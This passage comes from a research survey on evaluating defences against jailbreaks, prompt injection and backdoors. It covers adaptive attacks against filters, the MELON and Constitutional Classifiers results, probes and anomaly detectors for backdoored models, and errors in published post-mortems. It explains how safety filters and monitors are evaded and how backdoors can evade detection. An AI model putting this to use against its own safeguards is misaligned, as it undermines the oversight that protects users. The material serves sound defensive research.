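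Researchers usually test filters on static sets of known attacks. Wang and colleagues tested static and adaptive attacks, both spread over several messages. The static attacks succeeded 23% of the time without a filter and 11% with the best filter. The adaptive attack succeeded 91% of the time without a filter and at least as often with 11 of the 13 filter setups; its lowest success rate with any setup was 64%. The static and adaptive attacks used different harmful requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting.

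### High scores on familiar attacks

A filter can score well on a static test set by learning patterns specific to that set. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets and trained classifiers to recognize the malicious ones. In the usual test, where researchers set aside some prompts from every dataset and train on the rest, one classifier's AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin instead left out each dataset in turn and trained on the others, its AUROC on the missing datasets, averaged over all their prompts, was only 0.912, even though nobody was trying to fool the classifier in either test.

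One explanation is that the classifier had learned to recognize which dataset a prompt came from. Several datasets contained only attacks and several only harmless text, so a classifier could do well by, for example, treating anything that looked like an email from a particular company as harmless. Fomin showed that a second classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, so the prompts contained the information needed for this shortcut.

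To find out whether the first classifier used such shortcuts, Fomin calculated how much of a feature's weight survived when each dataset was left out of training:

retention = min over datasets ( weight without that dataset / weight with all datasets )

A feature that reflects attacks in general should have a retention near 1. Across the models tested, 28% to 44% of the most important features depended heavily on particular datasets. Accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on datasets that mixed attacks and harmless prompts, where knowing the source doesn't reveal whether a prompt is an attack, so recognizing the dataset can't be the whole explanation. The classifier had probably also learned signs of attack specific to each dataset.

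In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones, and found a much larger gap in accuracy between the two sets. The best filter overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the filters had seen the public prompts in training.

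The two sets aren't directly comparable, because 600 of the public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were. A filter that blocked nothing would score 46% on the first set and 7% on the second, a gap of 39 points that has nothing to do with its training data. But Qwen3Guard did get worse at recognizing harm. Its scores imply that it caught at least 83% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

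That drop may have occurred because the filter had seen the public prompts before, or because the new prompts were harder, since many presented a harmful request as research or business. Researchers could separate these two causes by testing the filter on the public requests in the new framings and on new requests in the old framings.

### Twelve defenses tested again

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations published the most direct comparison of static and adaptive tests. They chose twelve defenses: three that add instructions to the prompt, three that train the model against attacks, four filters, and two that rely on a secret. One of the trained defenses, Circuit Breakers, alters the model's internal representations. For most of the twelve, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

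The researchers attacked each defense with methods they could adapt to it, including automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. They also checked every successful attack by hand, so that mistakes by an automated grader wouldn't count as successes. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. For example, the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore planted instructions, rose from 2% on a static test to 96%.

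For the filters, the researchers used 80 scenarios in which an AI agent works with email, calendars or chat and comes across text planted by an attacker. In each scenario, they tried a fixed attack and then an automated search that could make up to 800 attempts:

| Attack success | Gemini-2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini-2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
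| No filter | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a filter, so even a filter that did nothing would get a perfect score in that test. The search succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios on the same model, which is good evidence that the test was at fault.

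PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate, but with it the Gemini agent completed 39% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 74% without a filter. Protect AI reduced legitimate work by the same amount, yet the search still succeeded against it 90% of the time, so blocking more text doesn't fully explain PIGuard's lower rate. The researchers left out some scenarios for Protect AI, however.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and the search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. Hundreds of people could try each scenario but the search had only one run, so this doesn't show that a typical person is better than the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the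 other two did worse than the search.

The share of individual attempts that succeed is even harder to interpret. On one Gemini model, 9.3% of the participants' attempts succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The filter is unlikely to have made attacks easier. Differences in who took part and how much they had practiced are a more plausible explanation.

Newer defenses limit what an agent is allowed to do instead of trying to recognize malicious text. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that their developers again tested them on fixed sets of attacks.

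### A defense that relied on a secret

An evaluation can also fail because it assumes the attacker knows too little. MELON, one of the twelve defenses, protects agents from planted instructions by running the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a different task that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. If the agent tries to take the same actions in both runs, the planted text probably caused them, and MELON raises an alarm.

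Nasr and colleagues could measure the value of this secret by changing what the attacker knew. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, they got these results:

| Defense and attacker | Attack success |
|---|---|
| MELON, attacker doesn't know how it works | 76% |
| MELON, attacker knows how it works | 95% |
| No defense | 100% |

MELON's developers assumed that attackers would not know about the defense. The search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without that knowledge and in 95% with it, so the assumption explains 19 points, or about a fifth, of the 95% success rate.

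The attacker's knowledge of the defense explains much more of MELON's lost protection than of the attacks' overall success. MELON lowered attack success by 24 points against the uninformed attacker but by only 5 against the informed one, so 19 of the 24 points depended on the attacker not knowing about the defense. Both calculations rest on a difference of about 15 scenarios out of 80. The researchers note that the search varies a lot from run to run, so repeated runs would be needed to measure the effect precisely.

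Evaluations can also assume an attacker with too few resources, but more attempts don't always make an attack stronger. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested a more recent Gemini model with its built-in and external defenses on. An existing attack succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, and giving it more turns didn't seem to help. A better attack succeeded in 6 with at most 25 queries to the model. These rates are far lower than those from 2025, but the 2025 search could make 800 attempts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the defenses have improved.

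### Classifier errors and missing context

Unrepresentative tests and unrealistic assumptions about the attacker explain why a filter's published score was too high, but not why the filter missed a particular attack. Sometimes the classifier misjudges text that contains clear signs of harm. In other cases, the text looks harmless, and nobody could recognize the attack without knowing more about the situation.

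For example, an email asking an assistant to send the latest invoice to an outside accountant might be routine at one company and an attempt to steal information at another. The words are identical, so a filter that sees only the email must either allow both or block both. A list of each company's accountants would help the filter distinguish the two cases, but more training examples wouldn't.

Investigators could separate these two causes by showing people exactly the text the filter received. If people recognize the attack, the filter made an error that better training might correct. If they can't, the filter needs more context. Nasr and colleagues write that many of their successful attacks were not obviously harmful, and that filters couldn't catch them without context unless they also blocked harmless text much more often. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by asking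 people to label the same text.

The problem is easier when the developer knows exactly what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker, in over 20,000 attempts, to test nine ways to stop a model from revealing secrets. The defenses that depended on the model's own behavior all eventually failed. The only defense that held was an output filter written in ordinary program code, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts. This is probably because the developer already knows which secrets must not appear, so the program doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions.

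### Anthropic's post-mortem of its own filters

In 2025, Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers, filters it developed for its own products, on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them.

A 4.4% success rate offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

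1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 4.4% chance of getting past the filter (p = 0.044) and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds passes 50% after 16 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks one attack will probably block similar ones, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

Anthropic then invited the public to try to get detailed answers from the system to eight questions about chemical weapons, preferably with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works for all eight. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. So the filters were hard to defeat, but not as hard as a 95% block rate might suggest.

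In a later post-mortem, Anthropic attributed part of the weakness to using separate filters for inputs and outputs. Some attacks produced answers that looked harmless unless they were read together with the request. Because the filters lacked this context, the company replaced them with an "exchange classifier" that checks the answer alongside the request.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested this fix and two later versions with paid attackers. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it got harmful answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give:

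| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Final production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The exchange classifier halved the rate, as the explanation predicts, but the numbers are small. If the first two systems had been equally vulnerable, chance would have produced a result at least this favorable to the new one about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. Chance would produce a result that good less than 5% of the time. But the later systems also had newer classifiers, and the company had changed the questions and rewards.

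The systems in the first comparison also differed in other ways. The old output filter was a smaller model than the exchange classifier, so some of the improvement may have come from size. The systems also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little. A cleaner test would run the same classifier with and without the request.

Missing context doesn't explain every failure of the old filters either. Cunningham and colleagues note that many disguised answers can be understood without the request. When the output filter missed one of those, the failure was a classifier error, because the answer alone contained enough information to flag it.

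No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final production system in more than 1,700 hours of testing. That result is meaningful, but it depends on who was testing. Participants in the paid program had also found none for the two-stage system, but experts outside the program later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed a new automated attack, according to CNAS (2026), a US think tank. UK AISI reports that it found universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5.

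Companies and attackers may also disagree about what counts as a failure. After a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. That standard is reasonable for a filter meant to prevent catastrophic misuse. But a filter with no universal jailbreak can still let some harmful answers through, and an attacker may need the answer to only one question.

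### Ordinary attackers and realistic tests

A filter that fails against experts can still be worth using. Nasr and colleagues say that filters are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Their results also suggest that filters slow a determined attacker. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 attempts to find its first successful attack when there was no filter, and between 21 and 46 when there was one. These medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the delay.

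A jailbreak that gets past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 and tested it on difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one jailbreak and to 49% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that other jailbreaks could reduce accuracy less.

A stricter filter blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted more false alarms as a result. Anthropic says its other safeguards include access controls, monitoring of past conversations and rapid response to new jailbreaks.

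Eykholt and colleagues base their objection that academic threat models are unrealistic largely on these other safeguards. Attackers usually have to probe a system many times before they succeed, and a company can watch for this. Many academic tests instead give the attacker unlimited, unnoticed access to the model. The automated search in the twelve-defense study even received each filter's confidence score, which someone planting text on a website would not normally see.

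This objection is strongest when attackers have to use the company's own service. In its week-long public test, Anthropic left the filters unchanged and told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. In normal use, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the filters, and attackers would have to check for themselves whether an answer was correct. Monitoring helps less if attackers can practice on their own copy of a filter, or if they plant text for somebody else's agent to find, because then they have no account to suspend.

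The extra information doesn't explain all the failures in the twelve-defense study either, because the human participants produced hundreds of successful attacks on systems with filters without knowing whether a defense was present. A company can reasonably argue that monitoring would have caught many of these people, but that claim is about the whole system and needs its own test with the monitoring switched on.

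Testing the whole system can also reveal failures unrelated to the classifier's accuracy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. The company first released models with bioweapon filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters didn't run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

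## How is a false assumption about a model's internals exposed?

Most filters check text, but a defense can also use a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input. Such a defense usually relies on a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Suppose researchers record a model's activations for 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests and find a pattern that is strong in nearly all the harmful ones. They then block every request for which the pattern's strength exceeds a threshold.

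This works only if the pattern goes with harm in general, and not just in those 1,000 requests. Latent separability, which many backdoor detectors rely on, is an assumption of the same kind. Each way it can fail calls for a different test:

| What may be wrong | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The signal reflects wording or format | See whether counting words works as well, and remove the surface cues |
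| Other harmful inputs don't produce the signal | Test kinds of input that were not in the training data |
| The behavior doesn't depend on the signal | Change the signal and see whether the behavior changes |

A detector can identify a behavior from a signal that doesn't cause it, just as a smoke alarm detects a fire from its smoke. But an attacker may then be able to change the signal and keep the behavior. A defense that suppresses a signal to stop a behavior, as some unlearning methods do, can work only if the behavior depends on that signal.

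### Eyes, noses and mouths

An early defense of this kind protected face recognition. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) assumed that a network recognizes ordinary photographs by features people can see, such as eyes and noses, and that adversarial examples work through other neurons. To find the neurons for noses, they swapped noses between photographs and kept the neurons that reacted to a new nose but not to a new face around the same nose.

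They then made a copy of the network with these neurons strengthened and the others weakened. The defense flagged any picture in which the two networks identified different people. It caught 94% of adversarial images from seven attacks and wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary photographs.

Their ablations already raised a question about the explanation:

| Images flagged | Ordinary photographs | Attack with a visible patch | Attack with printed glasses | One-step gradient attack |
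|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full defense | 9.91% | 97% | 85% | 91% |
| Only strengthening the facial-feature neurons | 2.33% | 8% | 16% | 46% |
| Only weakening the others | 7.87% | 94% | 71% | 86% |
| Full defense without the nose neurons | 27.41% | 97% | 78% | 94% |

Weakening the neurons not tied to facial features accounted for most of the detection of these attacks. That fits the assumption, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that adversarial examples are fragile and almost any disturbance to the network changes its answer. Repeating the test with randomly chosen neurons in place of the facial-feature ones would distinguish between the two explanations. Leaving out the nose neurons barely affected detection but nearly tripled the false alarms, which suggests that these neurons help the network recognize ordinary faces.

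In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) attacked the original network and ignored the detector. The detector flagged none of his final adversarial images, though it flagged some ordinary ones. He needed a median of 25 attempts per image to get past the detector. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the detector would have rejected about 97% of them, so the published detection rate may be accurate for a single attempt. But Tao and colleagues had stated no threat model and did not limit an attacker to one attempt.

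The break shows that the detector was unreliable, but not why. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, found that the results depended heavily on the setting β, which controls how much the defense strengthens the chosen neurons. With the published value of 60, they got detection rates between 19% and 66% in six tests where Tao and colleagues had reported 85% to 98%. They could match the published rates only by tuning β to the attack, with values from 8 to 19, which a defender can't do without knowing which attack to expect.

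Ma and colleagues repeated Carlini's attack and found that lowering β from 60 to 5 let the detector catch every image that had evaded it. They conclude that the defense still works against this attack. But they don't report the false alarm rate at 5, so the detector may also be flagging many clean images. They also reused images selected to evade the detector at 60, so a new attack designed for 5 might succeed.

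### Harm or familiar wording?

More recent probes are meant to recognize harmful requests to language models. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one dataset of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. The probes were consistently more than 98% accurate on other requests from the same two datasets.

They then tried naive Bayes, a simple method that only counts words and short phrases, on the same task. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most pairs of datasets. Wording alone was therefore almost enough to tell the datasets apart. The probes' high accuracy was no evidence that they detected anything deeper, though this doesn't prove that they relied on wording.

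For a more direct test, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless and keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then had it rephrase the harmless versions. These are the results for HarmBench requests:

| Share classified correctly | Harmful original | Harmless, same structure | Harmless, rephrased |
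|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The Llama probe wrongly flagged 79% of the harmless requests when they kept the original structure and only 2% after rephrasing. Since both versions were harmless, the phrasing must have caused most of the errors. Individual words also caused errors, and the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

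Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned surface patterns instead of harmfulness, but they didn't rephrase the harmful requests as a control. A probe that labeled every rephrased request harmless would get the same high scores in the last column. If the probes still detected rephrased harmful requests, they would be relying on more than sentence structure.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) asked the models directly whether a request was safe, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. To use this ability, they added an instruction to classify the request and read the probe after it. This raised average AUROC by up to about 4 points on datasets left out of training, while adding an irrelevant sentence to the Llama model's input made almost no difference. But an instruction to sort requests into classes labeled only "A" and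 "B" helped about as much as one that named malicious and harmless requests. David and Fomin therefore don't claim that the improved probe detects harmfulness.

### New data and old thresholds

Wang and colleagues also tested their probes on datasets from other sources. A Llama probe trained on harmful requests from one collection caught 29.0% of those in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench. One Gemma probe caught none of the HarmBench requests. Across all the models, the probes still classified 79% to 95% of new harmless requests correctly.

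A probe that misses most new attacks may have lost the signal, or the signal may still be there but too weak to reach the old threshold. Researchers can tell these cases apart with AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, but not with accuracy on a dataset of only harmful requests. Fomin's probes kept a high AUROC on datasets left out of training. They were trained on many more datasets than Wang and colleagues' probes, so more varied training may preserve much of the signal.

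David and Fomin report that dataset shortcuts, an obvious possible explanation, do not causally account for the remaining drop. In causal tests, neither removing the directions that identified datasets nor reweighting the examples closed the gap.

A deployed probe has a fixed threshold, so it can fail even when its AUROC is high. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies cases where developers update a model but keep the old probe. It reports that measuring false alarms on harmless prompts at the deployed threshold detects most of the damaging updates, while checking only how the probe ranks inputs misses most of them.

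### A backdoor with ordinary activations

Anomaly detectors don't need examples of harm. They learn what a model's activations look like on trusted inputs and flag anything unusual. One standard method uses the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where h is the activation, μ the average for trusted inputs, and Σ their normal variation. A difference counts for less in a direction where trusted inputs already vary a lot.

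*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tested this method, a variant called Mahalanobis++, and two others, VAE and TED. VAE compresses and rebuilds activations and flags those it rebuilds badly, while TED looks at how activations are arranged relative to one another. One backdoored model was triggered by a fixed tag in the prompt. Another replied with a hostile message instead of helping when a biography suggested that the user was a software engineer. The researchers trained one more model so that its activations on triggered inputs would be hard to distinguish from normal ones.

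| AUROC | Fixed tag | Software engineer's biography | Deliberately hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| VAE | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |

Three of the four detectors performed close to chance on the biography backdoor. Although nobody had tried to hide this backdoor, every detector except VAE did worse on it than on the deliberately hidden backdoor.

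The model answered software engineers differently, so its activations must have differed somewhere. The detectors relied on that difference looking unusual. But a model that reads biographies has to represent people's jobs anyway, so the trigger may not have produced unusual activations. The researchers similarly suggest that working out the job from context naturally hides the trigger.

The two backdoors also differed in their prompts and in how long the models trained. Longer training probably wasn't the problem, because it made the fixed tag easier to detect. Planting the tag in a model trained on the same biographies would test whether the prompts mattered.

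### Changing the signal

To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to intervene on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a published truth probe this way on a Gemma model instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely they matched the probe and then by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "true" and "false". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

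They then removed groups of features while the model ran:

h′ = h − Σ fᵢ dᵢ

where fᵢ is how active a feature is and dᵢ its direction. Removing features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and random ones 1%. The model still answered "true" or "false" every time, so the removals hadn't simply broken it.

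The contrast was weaker when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the rest. The shared features changed 12.2% of the answers, and the probe-only features changed 8.5%. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a sharper contrast in a smaller Llama model, where removing probe-only features changed none of the model's top predictions.

A statistically significant probe can also find a direction whose removal has no visible effect. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examines directions associated with a model giving up its answer. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no visible effect, although the score of 0.632 was statistically significant. Removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions from three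 models are too few to establish a score above which a probe can be trusted.

Nor does a failed intervention prove that the model doesn't need the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a simple example in which a model stores the same value y twice:

h = (y, y), and after removing the first copy, h′ = (0, y)

If the model uses the second copy, its behavior stays the same even though it needs y. If it uses the first, its behavior changes even though y is still available. Neither result shows how the model would behave without y.

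Jiang tested this on small models that tracked, for example, how deeply brackets were nested. After removing the direction a probe had found, Jiang trained a new probe, which recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. Jiang then removed directions until no linear probe could do better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task as a result, but less than 3% when Jiang removed the same number of random directions. Training a new probe would be a useful check on the two capitulation directions that seemed to do nothing.

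### What internals can add

Defenses built on internal representations have also failed under adaptive testing. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes one that still failed after several recalibrations, which suggests that the problem was its design rather than its tuning.

Activations can still contain useful information that a text filter lacks. At the same false alarm rate, Fomin's probes detected more attacks on agents and more attacks hidden in outside data than PromptGuard 2, LlamaGuard and a Llama model acting as a judge. This may be partly because PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard accept only text and can't take in the definitions of an agent's tools.

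Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that a model's later processing helps probes detect harmful requests. Probes on the last layer caught 34% to 43% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 23% to 33% for probes on the first layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes complement ordinary classifiers well in detecting cyber misuse. New kinds of data remained difficult for both, so poor generalization isn't unique to probes.

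Another response is to build a detector on a different assumption. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* proposes one that doesn't read activations. It changes the model's weights slightly many times and checks whether the loss on a suspect input rises and falls together with the loss on trusted inputs:

score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of Corr( ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w) )

where w is the altered weights and ℓ the loss, computed for x from the model's own answer. A low score suggests that the suspect input depends on different parts of the model. The reasoning is that a backdoor has to use weights that barely affect normal answers, since otherwise it would damage them and somebody would notice.

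This detector's AUROC was 0.982 on the biography backdoor and 1.000 on the hidden one. The researchers had trained the hidden backdoor to evade detectors that read activations, so the perfect score doesn't show how this detector would do against an attacker who targeted this detector's assumption. The detector needs far more computation than reading activations and a set of inputs known to be safe, so the researchers recommend using it alongside activation-based detectors.

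## How can a post-mortem be wrong?

Researchers who break a defense write their own attack code, choose a model to attack and interpret the results, so they can make the same kinds of mistakes as the defense's developers. For example, the group that re-evaluated *Ensemble everything everywhere* included researchers who had broken many other defenses, yet the first version of their paper contained a serious bug.

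### A limit that grew with every stage

The attack in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* ran PGD in stages, each starting from the image that the previous stage had produced. The code kept every pixel within 8/255 of the stage's starting image, when it should have measured from the original image. If x₀ is a pixel's original value and xₖ its value after k stages, the code guaranteed only that

|xₖ − x₀| ≤ |x₁ − x₀| + |x₂ − x₁| + … + |xₖ − xₖ₋₁| ≤ k · 8/255

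Each stage of the attack could change a pixel by up to another 8 brightness steps, so a pixel at brightness 100 could reach 108 after one stage and 132 after four. Fort, one of the defense's two developers, measured changes of 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 steps over the first four stages, which is nearly the maximum allowed. By default the attack ran for 20 stages, which allowed changes of up to 160 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

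From the 16th stage on, the limit was above 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. Every classifier fails at that level, so the near-zero accuracy in the first version was not evidence against this particular defense.

Fort had tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of every change, and his results didn't match the paper's. He then found the error in the group's private repository. The first author confirmed it on December 10, 2024, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later. The bug invalidated the original evidence, but the corrected attack still leaves only 11.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which supports the original conclusion that the published robustness was far too high.

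The corrected version also recommends saving the adversarial images and scoring them with a separate program. That program would load the original images, measure the largest change to any pixel, and run the unmodified defense. The faulty code used each stage's starting image as if it were the original, so a check inside a stage would have found nothing wrong. A separate program would have found changes of almost 31/255 after four stages. It would also detect attack code that accidentally alters the defense. But it can't detect an attack that is too weak, because it scores only the images the attack produced.

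### DEEPSEC

Errors in a shared testing platform can distort the results for many defenses at once. DEEPSEC, which Ling and colleagues presented at IEEE S&P 2019, re-implemented many attacks and defenses so that researchers could compare them. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, examined four of the attacks and one defense and found at least one significant flaw in each. The attacks were much too weak:

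| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Success rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack (FGSM) | 30.4% | 66%, Carlini's version on the same model |
| Attack that changes few pixels (JSMA) | 76% | 95%, official version |
| Many-step gradient attack (BIM) | 75.6% | 100%, earlier research |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100%, earlier research |

When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's one-step attack 16 times, it succeeded 32.7% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. His own version succeeded 66% of the time, almost five standard deviations more, so chance can't explain the gap. But the same variation makes many of DEEPSEC's comparisons, which were reported without error bars, unreliable. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6.8 × √2 ≈ 9.6 points, so two equally strong attacks could easily appear to differ by 10 points.

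DEEPSEC's experimental design was also flawed. DEEPSEC described its tests as white-box, but it created adversarial images for an undefended model and replayed them against the defended ones. A defended model can resist replayed images and still have adversarial examples of its own.

DEEPSEC also tested defenses only on the attack images that had fooled the undefended model, which made a weak attack look stronger than an improved version of it. Against one defense, the weak attack succeeded on 39% of 134 images, or about 52, while the improved one succeeded on 16.3% of 1,000, or 163.

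Other errors made a good defense look bad. DEEPSEC's version of adversarial training used a smaller network than the method requires, mixed in unaltered images, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. These differences may be why DEEPSEC ranked it below a weaker kind of adversarial training. A researcher who trusted that ranking might have tried to explain why adversarial training fails, when only DEEPSEC's version had failed.

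Carlini recommends comparing every new implementation with existing ones. This catches many mistakes, but not those the implementations share. For example, he recommended a library called CleverHans, and Pintor and colleagues later found that its PGD code discarded some successful attacks.

### Graders that count failed attacks as successes

Automated graders that judge language models' answers can mistake a failed attack for a successful one. They are less reliable than checking whether a classifier gave an image the wrong label, which anyone can do.

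*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests such graders against 6,642 human judgments. The researchers ran five attacks on four models and kept the answers that one automated grader considered harmful. People and four other graders then judged these answers. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders were right only slightly more often than chance. A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. On answers from a Llama model, one grader's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

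These figures cover only answers that the first grader flagged as harmful. The sample left out the rest, including plain refusals, which are usually easy to judge. But the flagged answers determine an attack's reported success rate. It is unclear how many of the sampled answers were harmful, because the paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers but says the harmful ones make up 78% of the total.

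Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a grader's mistakes. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and counts as successful if the grader flags any answer as harmful. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent. Even if the model never gives a harmful answer, the chance of at least one false success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and almost 100% after 10,000. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the grader, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people also considered harmful. This correction removes false successes but doesn't add harmful answers that the grader missed.

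Graders tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. One grader was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time when all the others were wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, the two figures would have been about the same. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that how easily an attack can manipulate a grader depends heavily on the grader's model and prompt template.

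Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand. When there are too many for that, people can check a random sample. The sample should include answers that the grader labeled harmless, and it should come from both the defended and the undefended model, since a defense can change how answers look. Circuit Breakers, for example, trains a model to respond to harmful requests with meaningless text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that such text might cause further grading errors, but didn't test this.

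### Attacking a different claim or a different model

A post-mortem can be wrong if it judges a defense by attacks that its developers never claimed it would resist. DEEPSEC tested adversarial training against attacks that may change a few pixels by any amount, although developers usually claim that the method is robust only to small changes.

Developers can also define the threat model too narrowly after someone breaks their defense. Sabre's developers told Carlini that attacks that don't use gradients, including random noise, were outside their threat model. He replied that an attacker who can compute gradients can ignore them. They also told him that Sabre was meant to resist only the attacks the paper tested, a restriction the paper never mentioned. His objection is sound, because users have little reason to rely on a defense with no claimed protection against other attacks.

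Investigators also need to check that they are attacking the model behind the published results. Fort's complaint that the group had tested a demonstration model is reasonable on this point. Running the released code unchanged can reveal a mismatch. When Carlini did this with Sabre's fourth release, he measured 100% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, while the paper reported 93%. He concluded that this code could not have produced the published results.

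### Stopping at the first cause

Investigators who find one error that could explain a result may stop looking for others. An unnecessary wrapper in Sabre's first release accounted for nearly all of its apparent robustness on MNIST, since accuracy fell below 5% without it. The attack also used too few steps, and accuracy reached 0% when Carlini increased them from 7 to 100.

Neither problem explains why Sabre seemed so much better than earlier defenses. The Sabre paper reported that attacks on an adversarially trained MNIST model succeeded over 70% of the time at ε = 0.3, while Carlini gives the correct figure as 11%. The developers replied that they had trained this model against a 7-step attack instead of the usual 40-step one. Whatever the reason, the paper compared Sabre with an unusually weak version of adversarial training, which someone who examined only Sabre's own score would not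 have noticed.

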